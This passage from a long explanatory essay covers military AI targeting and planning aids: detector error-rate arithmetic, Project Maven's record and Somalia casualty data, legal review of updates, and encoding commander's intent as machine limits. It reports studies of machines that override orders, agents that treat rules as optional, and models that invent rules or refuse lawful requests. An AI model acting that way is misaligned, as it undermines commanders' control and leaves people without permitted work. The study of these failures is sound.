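| Civilian vehicles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 8% |
| Share of all vehicles sorted correctly | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The detector is the same in each column. It flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, so with M military and C civilian vehicles, the share of flags that are right is 0.90M / (0.90M + 0.05C). A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 18 (90 divided by 5). This raises the odds from 1:10 to 18:10 near the front, but only from 1:200 to 18:200 among the refugees. Flags are right half the time when there are 18 civilian vehicles for each military one, and less often when there are more civilian vehicles than that.

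The last row shows how a supplier's accuracy figure can mislead. A supplier could truthfully call this detector 95% accurate on both roads, although 92% of its flags are wrong on one of them. Its accuracy is slightly higher on that road, where a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

A commander therefore needs to know how often the system misses military vehicles and how often it wrongly flags civilian ones, plus the staff's estimate of the traffic. The estimate will be rough but still useful. If the refugee road actually held 30 military vehicles instead of 10, about 21% of the flags would be right, and the commander would probably make the same decision.

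In practice the error rates change too. If snow cut the share of military vehicles the detector finds from 90% to 30%, it would find three of the ten on the refugee road and still flag 100 civilian vehicles, so about 3% of the vehicles it flagged would be military.

### What the arithmetic means for precautions

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it sets no percentage. A commander who attacked every flagged vehicle on the refugee road would hit eleven civilian vehicles for each military one, and would not have met that requirement. On the road near the front, 50 of the 140 flagged vehicles are civilian, so a flag alone cannot justify an attack there either.

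The obvious remedy is to have an analyst check each flagged vehicle using a different source. Suppose the analyst is exactly as good as the detector, accepting 90% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. This would work tolerably near the front, where 81 military vehicles and two or three civilian ones pass both checks, so about 97% of what remains is military. It would be reckless on the refugee road, where eight military and five civilian vehicles pass, so nearly four in ten are still civilian.

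Even that result assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An analyst who studies the same blurred video as the system will probably also mistake a tractor for a gun carrier. If cloud or jamming removes every other source, the commander may have no feasible way to verify a target, and should then hold fire rather than lower the standard.

Lawyers judge an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who had the error rates could work out the 8% figure in a minute, so never having asked for them would be a poor excuse for not knowing it.

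A correct flag can also mislead a commander. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi describes the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria. Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

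By this account, the software made no error, because there was a vehicle. Before using any detector, a commander should find out whether a flag means "vehicle", "military vehicle" or "vehicle taking part in the fight". An overhead camera can help establish the first two but is seldom enough to establish the third.

### What a commander should ask

Probasco and colleagues sort a commander's questions under the system's scope, its data and the way people work with it.

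The commander should find out which terrain, seasons and vehicles the testers used, and ask for separate results for each. A system tested in ten deserts and one snowfield could have a good average score and still perform too poorly in snow for a commander about to operate there.

Scope also covers the task. Many newer systems accept requests in ordinary language, so an officer who has seen an assistant summarise reports well might ask it whether the drivers on the road look hostile, even though it may never have been tested for that. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use such systems beyond their scope without noticing, and want clear rules and software barriers to limit how they are used.

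They also want extra scrutiny of any system that predicts what people will do. Engineers can test a forecast of where a missile will land because its flight follows physical laws. An enemy choosing between two roads has good reason to be unpredictable, like an opponent at rock, paper, scissors, and no amount of data removes that uncertainty.

The commander needs to know how old the program's training images are and when the maps and lists it uses in operation were last updated. Klare reports that American maps of Minab, Iran, did not show that a building once part of a military base had become a school.

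Fresh data can still mislead if they are collected unevenly. If drones watch one road all day and another for an hour, the program will find more vehicles on the first, and a tired staff may conclude that the enemy is using that road more.

A commander also needs to know how the system fails. Missed vehicles endanger the force and wrongly flagged ones endanger civilians, and a supplier can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. If all 100 vehicles wrongly flagged on the refugee road are the same local make of farm lorry, every farmer who drives one is in danger. But a staff that knows about this fault can allow for it, which is much harder when the errors are random.

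The assessment should also cover the people who use the system. Probasco and colleagues treat the operator and the software as one system, since a good program with an untrained operator may do worse than assessing either alone would suggest. Large language models add a special difficulty because they can invent plausible reasons for a recommendation, and research cited in the report found that such reasons can make people more willing to accept bad advice.

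A British teaching case, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, made with the defence ministry's research laboratory, describes a hypothetical urgent strike that goes wrong because the software had flawed data on civilian movements. Its proposed remedies include software that shows the limits of its data and requires extra validation before it recommends an airstrike. These features are useful, but only for weaknesses that somebody has noticed. For example, a program can display a map's date, but it can't warn that a recent map is wrong.

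CSET also recommends organisational changes. Operators of systems that support lethal decisions should pass an examination and hold a formal qualification. Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance data with specialists. Each unit should have a "responsible AI officer", modelled on existing safety officers, who reports faults to a central store. The next unit to take the program into snow could then read about the problem beforehand.

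By this evening, most of that has either been done or can no longer be done in time. But the commander can still ask the staff to run the program on this morning's video of the road and compare its flags with what the analysts found. A few hundred vehicles are too few to measure a 5% error rate precisely, but they would probably be enough to show whether the program's accuracy had collapsed.

### Maven's record against human analysts

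Finally, the commander needs to consider what would happen without the program. Usually, people would do the same job more slowly and with mistakes of their own, so the commander needs to know how well they do it.

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures reported by The Kyiv Independent. These scores cover only one kind of object. They don't include a false-flag rate, so we can't use them in the calculation for the two roads, and they don't measure speed. A program that finds 60% of the tanks in a thousand images may be more useful than a soldier who finds 84% of those in ten images in the same time.

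It was hard to compare the algorithms with people. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), told The Wire China that the project's staff had no baseline for human performance. The staff also argued that the comparison was unfair because the algorithms were meant to search areas too large for people and pass what they found to a person for checking.

Claims about Maven's first months differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong even after early improvements. Both could be true, just as the invented detector sorts 95% of vehicles correctly on a road where most of its flags are wrong.

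Manson reports that the software became less accurate when it was used in new environments. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The software failed to recognise objects in snow and could not distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so it was useless for assessing damage. The scores recovered after the Americans gathered new satellite images and had the suppliers retrain the models.

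The 2024 figures are out of date, and current models are probably much better. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the wider targeting platform has improved dramatically since 2024, but its evidence covers speed and output, not recognition. Manson still describes weak results at sea, even though the military has collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships. A drop of spray on a single lens can interrupt tracking there. A commander can't assume that the old numbers still apply, or that a new model no longer fails in unfamiliar places as earlier ones did.

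### Updates and new legal reviews

Retraining restored Maven's performance in Ukraine, but officers were soon using software that differed from the version first tested. An update that improves a model's performance over snow may worsen it over sand. The commander should therefore ask what changed in the latest version and whether anyone has repeated the old tests on it.

A model can also become less accurate without any update, because conditions no longer match its training data. Engineers call this drift, and it can happen when trucks are repainted or the season changes.

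Whether a changed model needs a new legal review depends on the kind of system and the size of the change. The legal check in Directive 3000.09 applies to planned modifications of weapons as well as purchases. Article 36 covers any "new" weapon but does not define how much change makes an old weapon new.

The rules are weaker for software that only makes recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover such software, so no update to it, however large, triggers the directive's reviews.

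Maven shows how much a system can change. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, which had provided the platform's language functions, within six months. Palantir has said that its software can work with many models, according to CSIS, which may make the replacement easier for engineers. Officers could end up using the same screen with an unfamiliar model behind it, and test results from the old model would be poor evidence about the new one.

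A sensible rule would base the review of an update on how much it changes what the lawyers relied on when they approved the system. A faster map display changes none of it. Retraining on snow images changes the error rates, so engineers should repeat the tests and lawyers should see the results. If the update lets a vehicle detector pick out people, the lawyers should start their review again.

Changing a setting deserves the same care, though people may not think of it as a modification. Suppose an officer makes the invented detector more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of military vehicles but wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. On the refugee road, the share of flags that are correct drops from 8% to under 5%. CSET wants forces to be ready to adjust software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, which is reasonable if someone first works out the effect on civilians.

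A reasonable argument against reviewing every version of a system is that some updates are needed quickly. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson says that American officers supporting Ukraine pressed their suppliers to retrain algorithms overnight. A month of legal work on each version would have left them with software that couldn't recognise a tank.

The best compromise is probably for lawyers to approve in advance a range of changes and the test scores that each new version must reach. A version within the range could go into use once it reached those scores, and a version outside it would go back to the lawyers. CSET's proposal for frequent or continuous certification would help because it would produce the scores. The commander on the road can't conduct a legal review tonight, but can insist on keeping yesterday's version until somebody has tested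 the new one.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Recognition scores don't show whether AI makes strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, is a rare attempt to answer that question with evidence from the field.

Maven's algorithms reached the American special forces base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those from the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

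Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, but chance alone could produce a difference of this size because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

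The study can't show that Maven caused any of it. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised the number of strikes and deaths without the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not separate them from the rest.

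Manson's book reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, as Kraus recounts. The software may therefore have had no influence during some of the "after" period.

The death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 the US command for Africa still accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars thought the true number could be dozens of times higher. The official figure is hard to accept as a full count, although a monitor that relies on local reports may miss deaths or include doubtful ones.

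Despite these weaknesses, the study counts against a confident claim that early Maven protected civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The terrain wasn't unfamiliar to the models, either, because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. That may have been true for the Pentagon, but it was not true for the people living under the drones. Somalia was also a bad place to find out how often the system erred, because errors there attracted little attention.

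### Use it, limit it, consult it or refuse it

The commander on the road has four broad choices. One is to use the program freely, which makes most sense where the setting matches the tests, few civilians are present and delay would be dangerous. Manson has heard a similar argument that, in war at sea, the military could tolerate algorithms that detect a vessel without identifying it, once civilian ships have had time to leave a declared zone.

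Such a warning lowers the risk of hitting civilians, because it reduces civilian traffic. But a fishing boat that misses the warning because its radio is broken is still civilian, and the attacker still has to take feasible steps to check whether a vessel is civilian.

Limiting when a system can be used makes sense if it works well in conditions the commander can describe. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System can fire autonomously, but crews turn on its autonomous mode only under strict conditions and by following a set procedure. Probasco and colleagues want the same approach for decision aids, and want every deployment to be reversible.

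The commander might allow the program on the open stretch of road in daylight and withdraw it when refugee traffic appears. This choice depends on somebody noticing when the conditions change, so a limit such as "no heavy civilian traffic" is of little use unless somebody is monitoring the traffic.

The staff can also use the program to decide where to look. Even on the refugee road, a flag raises the chance that a vehicle is military from 0.5% to 8%, so analysts with one good camera could inspect the 109 flagged vehicles instead of all 2,010. Only one of the 1,901 unflagged vehicles is military, so the program could also help the staff decide which vehicles to leave alone. This works as long as everyone treats a flag as a reason to inspect a vehicle, not to shoot at it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that hard to keep up through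 a long night.

A commander is right to refuse a system when nobody can say how it will behave in the situation at hand. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders may not lawfully or ethically use a system they cannot reliably understand in that situation, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be better than a more advanced one. The operators in Somalia who tried Maven and then unplugged it had reached a similar conclusion.

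But Filler also thinks refusing to use AI can be a moral failure, because a commander who knows a more precise and tightly constrained AI system is available but chooses a familiar human process accepts avoidable deaths in order to feel innocent. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. A US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul killed ten civilians, and Maven had no part in it. One member of the Maven team later claimed that those people would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

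Nobody can test that claim. A model might have spotted a child whom the drone crew missed, or it might have labelled the car a threat and made everyone more certain. The general point is still sound, and some people whose job is to protect civilians accept it. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

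Whether a targeting system reduces civilian harm depends on the job officers give it. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* objects that developers optimise these systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets, not to reduce civilian harm. Finding targets faster can also offset any reduction in civilian deaths per strike. If the software halved deaths per strike but the force carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

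So the case against refusing is strongest for tools that look for civilians or check a target people have already chosen, and much weaker for tools that mainly lengthen the target list. In either case, the commander should compare the program with the actual alternatives on this road, including waiting for daylight.

Commanders may be losing the option of doing targeting work by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A unit of 20 can't do the same work by hand, so if its software proves unsuited to the place, its commander must either use it anyway or strike far less often.

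## Putting intent into orders and into the machine's limits

A commander who decides to use a system must pass that decision and its limits on to the people and machines that will act on it. The senior staff may have heard the commander explain the purpose in person, but a sergeant setting up a sensor has a printed order, and the sensor's software has only the values the sergeant types in. At each step someone restates the purpose more narrowly, and part of it can get lost.

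### From a spoken purpose to a list of settings

In an American operations order, the commander's intent opens the third of five paragraphs, which covers execution. The unit that receives the order begins with mission analysis, working out what the order requires before anyone proposes a plan. Its staff lists the tasks stated in the order and the implied tasks, which are unstated tasks that are necessary for the mission to succeed. The staff also lists what the unit must and must not do, and states the mission in one sentence.

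*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for planning software, has the software extract the higher commanders' intent and the stated tasks from the text of the order, where both usually appear, and leaves the implied tasks to the commander's judgment. This division makes sense because people can find an implied task only by thinking about the purpose. On the road to the besieged town, the order would include "hold the bridge" but might not include "find out whether the bridge can still carry lorries".

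Orders also get shorter on the way down. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that mission command depends on an uneven flow of information, with plentiful detail going up and brief, intent-focused direction coming down. They want AI to do much of the condensing. A tired platoon leader would welcome a short order, but the reason for a task is the easiest part to cut. The unit can carry out today's tasks without it, so nobody notices it is missing until the plan fails.

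At the bottom of the chain, an operator turns the order into settings. These usually cover the area where the machine may act, how long its permission lasts, which types of object it may act against, when it must get a person's approval, and what it does if it loses contact. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that commanders who cannot set such limits will not be able to field an autonomous system with confidence.

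Instructions that people easily understand can be hard to turn into machine settings. Engineers who build self-driving cars have the same trouble with traffic law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) explains that the law's drafters wrote for human drivers and relied on their background knowledge of roads, visibility and other people's intentions. Similarly, a sailor can follow the order "Keep clear of the fishing fleet", but a machine needs a distance, a way to recognise the fleet, and a rule for any boat that has strayed from it.

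Sometimes an order doesn't cover a setting. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system that turns written commands into mission settings for a spacecraft, sensibly requires its language model to extract only the intent the operator stated and leave everything else unspecified. A military version should also not start until an officer has filled in the blanks. If the software inserted a plausible default for what to do if the link is lost, the form would look complete and nobody would notice that no officer had made the choice.

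### A port that has to stay open

Suppose uncrewed boats carrying explosives threaten the port through which a region gets its grain and fuel. A commander must protect the port for ten days, until engineers finish a barrier across the harbour mouth. Merchant ships come and go, and the fishing fleet goes out every night. The force has an approved defensive system that can detect, follow and stop uncrewed boats without a person approving each one.

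The commander tells the staff: "Keep food and fuel moving through this port so that the region gets through the winter. Stop attack boats from reaching the quays or the anchored ships. Let fishing and trade go on, and harm no civilians." The table lists each part of that intent beside the limit that expresses it.

| Part of the intent | Limit the machine can apply | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
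| Protect the quays and anchored ships | Area: act only inside a marked zone around the harbour, and only report what happens beyond it | Whether the zone covers the best fishing ground |
| Protect them until the barrier is ready | Duration: permission ends each morning unless the commander renews it | A ceasefire that begins at midnight |
| Stop attack boats | Object types: uncrewed boats only, never a boat with people aboard | A fishing boat that looks empty because its crew are asleep below |
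| Let fishing and trade go on | Asking a person: before acting near a civilian vessel or in the shipping channel | How many interruptions captains will accept before they stay away |
| Harm no civilians | Lost link: begin no new action, keep tracking, try to reconnect | An attack that begins with jamming |
| Get the region through the winter | None | The reason for everything above |

The lost-link setting shows why engineers can't choose these values alone. Stopping the system when it loses contact protects the fisherman whom an officer would have recognised, but it also gives the enemy a good reason to jam the link. If the system carries on, it still protects the quay, but without the person who was supposed to handle the doubtful cases. This commander would probably want it to stop when the whole fishing fleet is at sea, but might let it carry on during a stormy night when every fishing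 boat is in harbour.

The system's settings don't include the reason for keeping the port open. Suppose the system halts every vessel it can't identify and holds it until an officer has looked at it. It stays within all five limits, no attack boat gets through, and the port is undamaged. The system's log looks like a complete success. But after three nights of delays, the shipping companies send their grain ships elsewhere, leaving the port empty and the region hungry.

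The commander could solve this problem by adding a limit on how long the system may delay a merchant ship. But only somebody who knew why the port mattered would have thought of that limit, and the next surprise will need another one. The staff should therefore give operators the commander's own words along with the table, so that they can notice when the table is wrong.

Commanders also use intent to convey how much risk people should take. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on commanding robots, notes that under Australian doctrine, command guidance should indicate how ambitious a subordinate may be. A patrol-boat captain can take more risk at midnight than at dawn, when the fleet comes home. In a machine, the acceptable risk usually becomes a threshold, such as the level of certainty required before the software acts, which stays the same until somebody changes it.

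### The letter of an order and its purpose

Suppose a patrol-boat captain has orders to stay at the harbour mouth all night, and a grain ship loses its engine and drifts across the channel. A captain who leaves to tow the ship clear disobeys the order as written but does what the commander wanted.

A machine could fail here by staying at its post. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a guarded checkpoint, where somebody orders a language model to send all assets to the east gate immediately. Obeying would leave the other gates unwatched. The software prevents this by finding a policy that every gate must keep at least one asset. This works because somebody had anticipated the problem and written the policy.

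A machine that tries to serve the purpose of an order can also fail by getting that purpose wrong. A system whose goal is to keep the port safe might turn away every ship, because an empty harbour has nothing to attack. A human subordinate could make the same mistake, but most would find the idea odd enough to ask before doing it.

Researchers have studied when a machine should refuse an order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) considers agents that override an order to protect the plan behind it, with guide robots as an example. Guide dogs already do this when they refuse to step into traffic on command. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine that always complies may be unsafe. But machines will sometimes be wrong to refuse, so people must be able to overrule them. Examining every order would also cause delays.

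War is much harder than a street crossing, where the dog and its owner both want to avoid the car and no one is trying to fool the dog. If a defensive system holds back near fishing boats, as it should, the enemy has a reason to send attack boats in among them.

A cautious compromise is to let the machine do less than its orders allow without asking, but never more. It could decline to stop a boat whose status was doubtful, but could not widen its own zone to chase one. This protects civilians from a machine's bad guesses about purpose, but it means some attacks will be missed. The commander also has to decide in advance when doing nothing would be wrong, rather than leave that to a default. Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks whether an autonomous vessel that finds a stranded boat should help if helping would reveal its position.

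Orders also mix firm rules with advice, and trained officers can usually tell which is which more dependably than language models can. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of AI agents that ignore instructions, gives the example of an agent that must use a calculator but does a simple sum itself. The answer may be right, but developers have no clear way to control which rules the agent will treat as optional. The study suggests writing mandatory constraints separately from guidance. At the port, "never act against a boat with people aboard" should be a constraint that no language model can reinterpret, while a preference for patrolling the northern side can stay as guidance. Enforcing the constraint while the system runs is a separate engineering task.

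### How well language models read orders

The most detailed test so far is of mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) gave 20 language models ten invented crises. Each crisis had a packet of ten to twelve staff documents, including the order, intelligence reports, legal annexes and the commander's guidance, and some of the documents conflicted. Each model had to write an analysis of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded it against a checklist by military planners, who wrote 1,257 items across the ten crises.

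The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across models, the pass rate was 58% for points a single document stated outright, 49% for points that required combining several facts, and 33% for judgments the model had to infer. Models did well on what the unit must and must not do (72%) and on the higher mission and intent (66%). They did badly on what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%) and on the points at which a decision would be needed (38%).

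At the port, a model with this profile would probably copy "let fishing and trade go on" into its analysis, but would be less likely to include that somebody must decide, before the first night, what to do if a damaged tanker blocks the channel.

A model can repeat a commander's intent without connecting it to the task, as Claude Opus 5 did in one of the invented crises. American forces are protecting civilians in Cuba, and the commander wants this to weaken the regime's hold. The model listed the regime's weak points in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, although the documents contained every fact it needed.

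About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a busy officer to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. The models also made about four outright errors in each analysis, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high didn't reliably help. It changed the score by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect analysis scores 1, and sometimes lowered it.

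No human staff wrote an analysis to compare with the 62%, which would have taken a planning team a week or more for each crisis. Experienced planners also disagree about what counts as a pass. When four of them graded the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26. The word limit also lowered scores, and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.078 without it. These results show which parts of the software's work need the closest checking, but they can't show that a commander would be better off without the software, because a human staff might miss a good deal too.

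In a smaller experiment, Solanki and colleagues gave four small open models commands instead of long documents. They simulated the guarded checkpoint with drones and ground robots, and ran the models on an ordinary computer. The commands ranged from routine patrols to requests that broke policy. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, did best, with a 100% success rate and an average response time of about four seconds.

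That is encouraging for simple orders, but the safeguards have weak points. The software looks up the three policies whose wording best matches the command, so it could miss a relevant rule that uses different words. A second check then compares the model's decision with policy, but Solanki and colleagues used the same underlying model to make the decision and to check it, so a misreading of "all assets" in the first step may well be repeated in the second.

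*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military law and doctrine, found much the same pattern as MA-Bench. The models were more reliable at spotting facts and stated constraints than at weighing competing values. Some invented rules to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. Refusals also affected the planning test, where a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 partway through every analysis of one crisis and four out of five analyses of another. A commander who relies on such a tool needs to know beforehand which subjects make it stop.

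The US Air Force has reported much better results for planning software, on a narrower task. In its DASH 2 experiment, teams had to match aircraft and weapons to a given set of targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That made the software roughly 400 times faster per plan. Major General Robert Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true, because people's plans also have flaws.

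In the next experiment, DASH 3, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme's team, said the team saw no hallucinations this time, Breaking Defense reported in January 2026.

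The comparison somewhat favors the machines because it sets the best software against people in general. A valid plan can also fail to serve the commander's intent. The software took account of fuel, time, routes, risk and the mix of forces, most of which a computer can calculate, but a plan could pass all of those checks and still wreck the bridge to the besieged town.

The number of plans creates another problem. In DASH 2, two suppliers' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, and if software picks the three that the commander sees, its selection rules will determine much of what the commander's intent is supposed to determine.

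### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article for Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University argue that by the time a strike proposed by an AI system reaches a person for approval, the system has already made many of the choices that matter. It may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the person with few real options.

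In the port example, suppose the software has spent the evening moving the defences to the north side. At two in the morning it prompts an officer to approve action against a boat close to the southern quay, with a fishing boat nearby. The officer can refuse, but may then lose the quay. The officer has a real decision to make, but it comes too late to protect both the quay and the fishermen. If the defences had been better placed at midnight, there would have been time to look again.

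Requiring approval for every earlier step would make the system too slow to be useful. Annett and Giordano propose instead to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide all the software's choices from the start. They describe the software's activity as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often something changes. Intent and policy change slowly, so they sit at the low end, while reactions to local events sit at the high end. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, much as the controls on a stereo turn the bass up and the treble down. The result is the system's actual behaviour, S(f). If the weighting works like an ordinary filter, S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

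Weights suit some parts of an intent, such as how much delay to trade is acceptable for how much extra safety, because these are questions of degree. Few commanders could tell whether the weight on trade should be 0.6 or 0.7, but their staff could show them that the machine would stop about four fishing boats a night with one value and about fifteen with the other, and the commander could choose between those results.

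Other parts don't suit weights. The rule against acting on a boat with people aboard must hold however great the threat to the quay. If the rule were one weight among many, a large enough threat could outweigh it. Annett and Giordano include firm constraints in their scheme, but the spectrum does not show how a constraint stays firm. How fast something changes is also a poor guide to how much the intent should govern it, since stopping a boat takes only seconds but is when the commander's purpose matters most.

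The mathematics is still undeveloped, and the article reports no test of it. The article defines S(f) as the system's resulting behaviour, but a figure caption labels the same symbol "supervisory constraints". The argument about timing is much stronger than the method, and a commander could already act on it by asking which choices the software makes before anyone sees a request. Annett and Giordano also accept that responsibility must then extend to how people configured the system, so an officer who approved the weights could not shift the blame to whoever used it.

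### Advance control directives

The book chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), which shares its main title with the later paper on robots, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that must act when people can't intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. People may be unable to intervene because the system acts too fast, as when it defends a network against a cyberattack, because it acts so slowly that nobody could stay alert, as on a long undersea patrol, or because it is out of contact.

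The directive would describe the system, the conditions it suits and the missions it may carry out. It would record the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep. A sentence such as "let fishing and trade go on" would therefore appear in the same document as the settings meant to carry it out.

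Most of the work comes before anyone signs. The commander, lawyers, engineers and operations staff would run the system through many simulated situations, which is the closest thing to asking a subordinate to explain an order back. They would slow down a fast system so that they could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they stayed attentive. At the port, the staff could simulate a foggy night with the fleet coming home, show the commander which boats the system would have stopped, and change the settings until the commander was satisfied.

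Devitt expects these documents to look very different from orders to people, because people need short orders with room for interpretation, while a machine needs many more authorised actions to cover a wide range of situations. A commander would have to write a brief paragraph for the captain and a long, exact document for the machine, and make sure that the two documents agree. Senior commanders would have to understand, at least in summary, the directives of every autonomous system below them.

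In the medical comparison, a patient's directive counts for more if it follows long, well-informed conversations with doctors than if it follows a single chat. The same standard applies to a commander's signature. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information cannot properly be responsible for what they sign. If a supplier knew that the port system confused fishing boats with attack boats in fog and did not disclose it, the commander's signature would count for much less.

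Medicine also supplies the best evidence against the idea. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve important outcomes. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment in enough depth. Devitt answers that a machine can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it won't revise the agreement.

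That answer works for narrow jobs, such as one of Devitt's less controversial examples, a robot that searches a tunnel for trapped miners. It works less well against an enemy, who, unlike a disease, can study the directive and look for gaps. The commander at the port also accepts risks on behalf of fishermen who were never asked, whereas a patient accepts risks to their own body. Devitt points out that commanders face legal liability and lasting moral distress if things go wrong, which might make them careful but doesn't give the fishermen a say.

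### Pfaff on whether the system fits

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study published in August, Pfaff (2026) asks when commanders should trust AI that helps them plan and command. A good track record is useful evidence if somebody can check the AI's answers, as when software labels a vehicle a tank. It is much weaker evidence for a plan, because nobody can know beforehand whether the plan will work, and a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

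Pfaff distinguishes puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, from mysteries, which more data may not settle. The commander faces a puzzle in working out whether a radar contact near the port is an uncrewed boat, and a mystery in judging whether the enemy wants to wreck the quays or just frighten the grain ships away. The choice of limits depends on the enemy's aim, because a defence that delays every ship helps an enemy who wants to frighten ships away.

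The study proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its surroundings. Three groups of measures would assess whether the system makes the situation easier to understand, whether it helps people form and test plausible explanations, and whether decisions improve with feedback. These measures would catch the failure at the port that the five limits missed. A display of threats alone would show nothing wrong while the harbour emptied, but adding ships' arrivals and departures would let the staff see that the purpose was not being met.

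In the Army targeting cycle that Pfaff describes, the commander gives intent and objectives in the first phase, when the staff decides what to target. The later phases are finding the targets, acting on them and assessing the results, and the assessment informs the next round of decisions. Pfaff warns that as machines take over more of the reasoning in between, operators may lose the ability to notice when the output departs from the commander's intent. Because the whole process also speeds up, people may grow more confident in it while understanding it less.

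Pfaff also discusses "cognitive resonance", a proposed score from 0 to 1 for how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. The score could be a rough measure of whether a system's recommendations reflect the commander's intent. But if the commander is wrong about the enemy, a system could score high by giving bad advice that matches the commander's expectations. Elsewhere in the study, Pfaff warns that people who judge AI by how well it matches their own experience may only reinforce their biases. A commander would do better to use the score to find disagreements worth discussing than to aim for 1.

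### When the intent goes out of date

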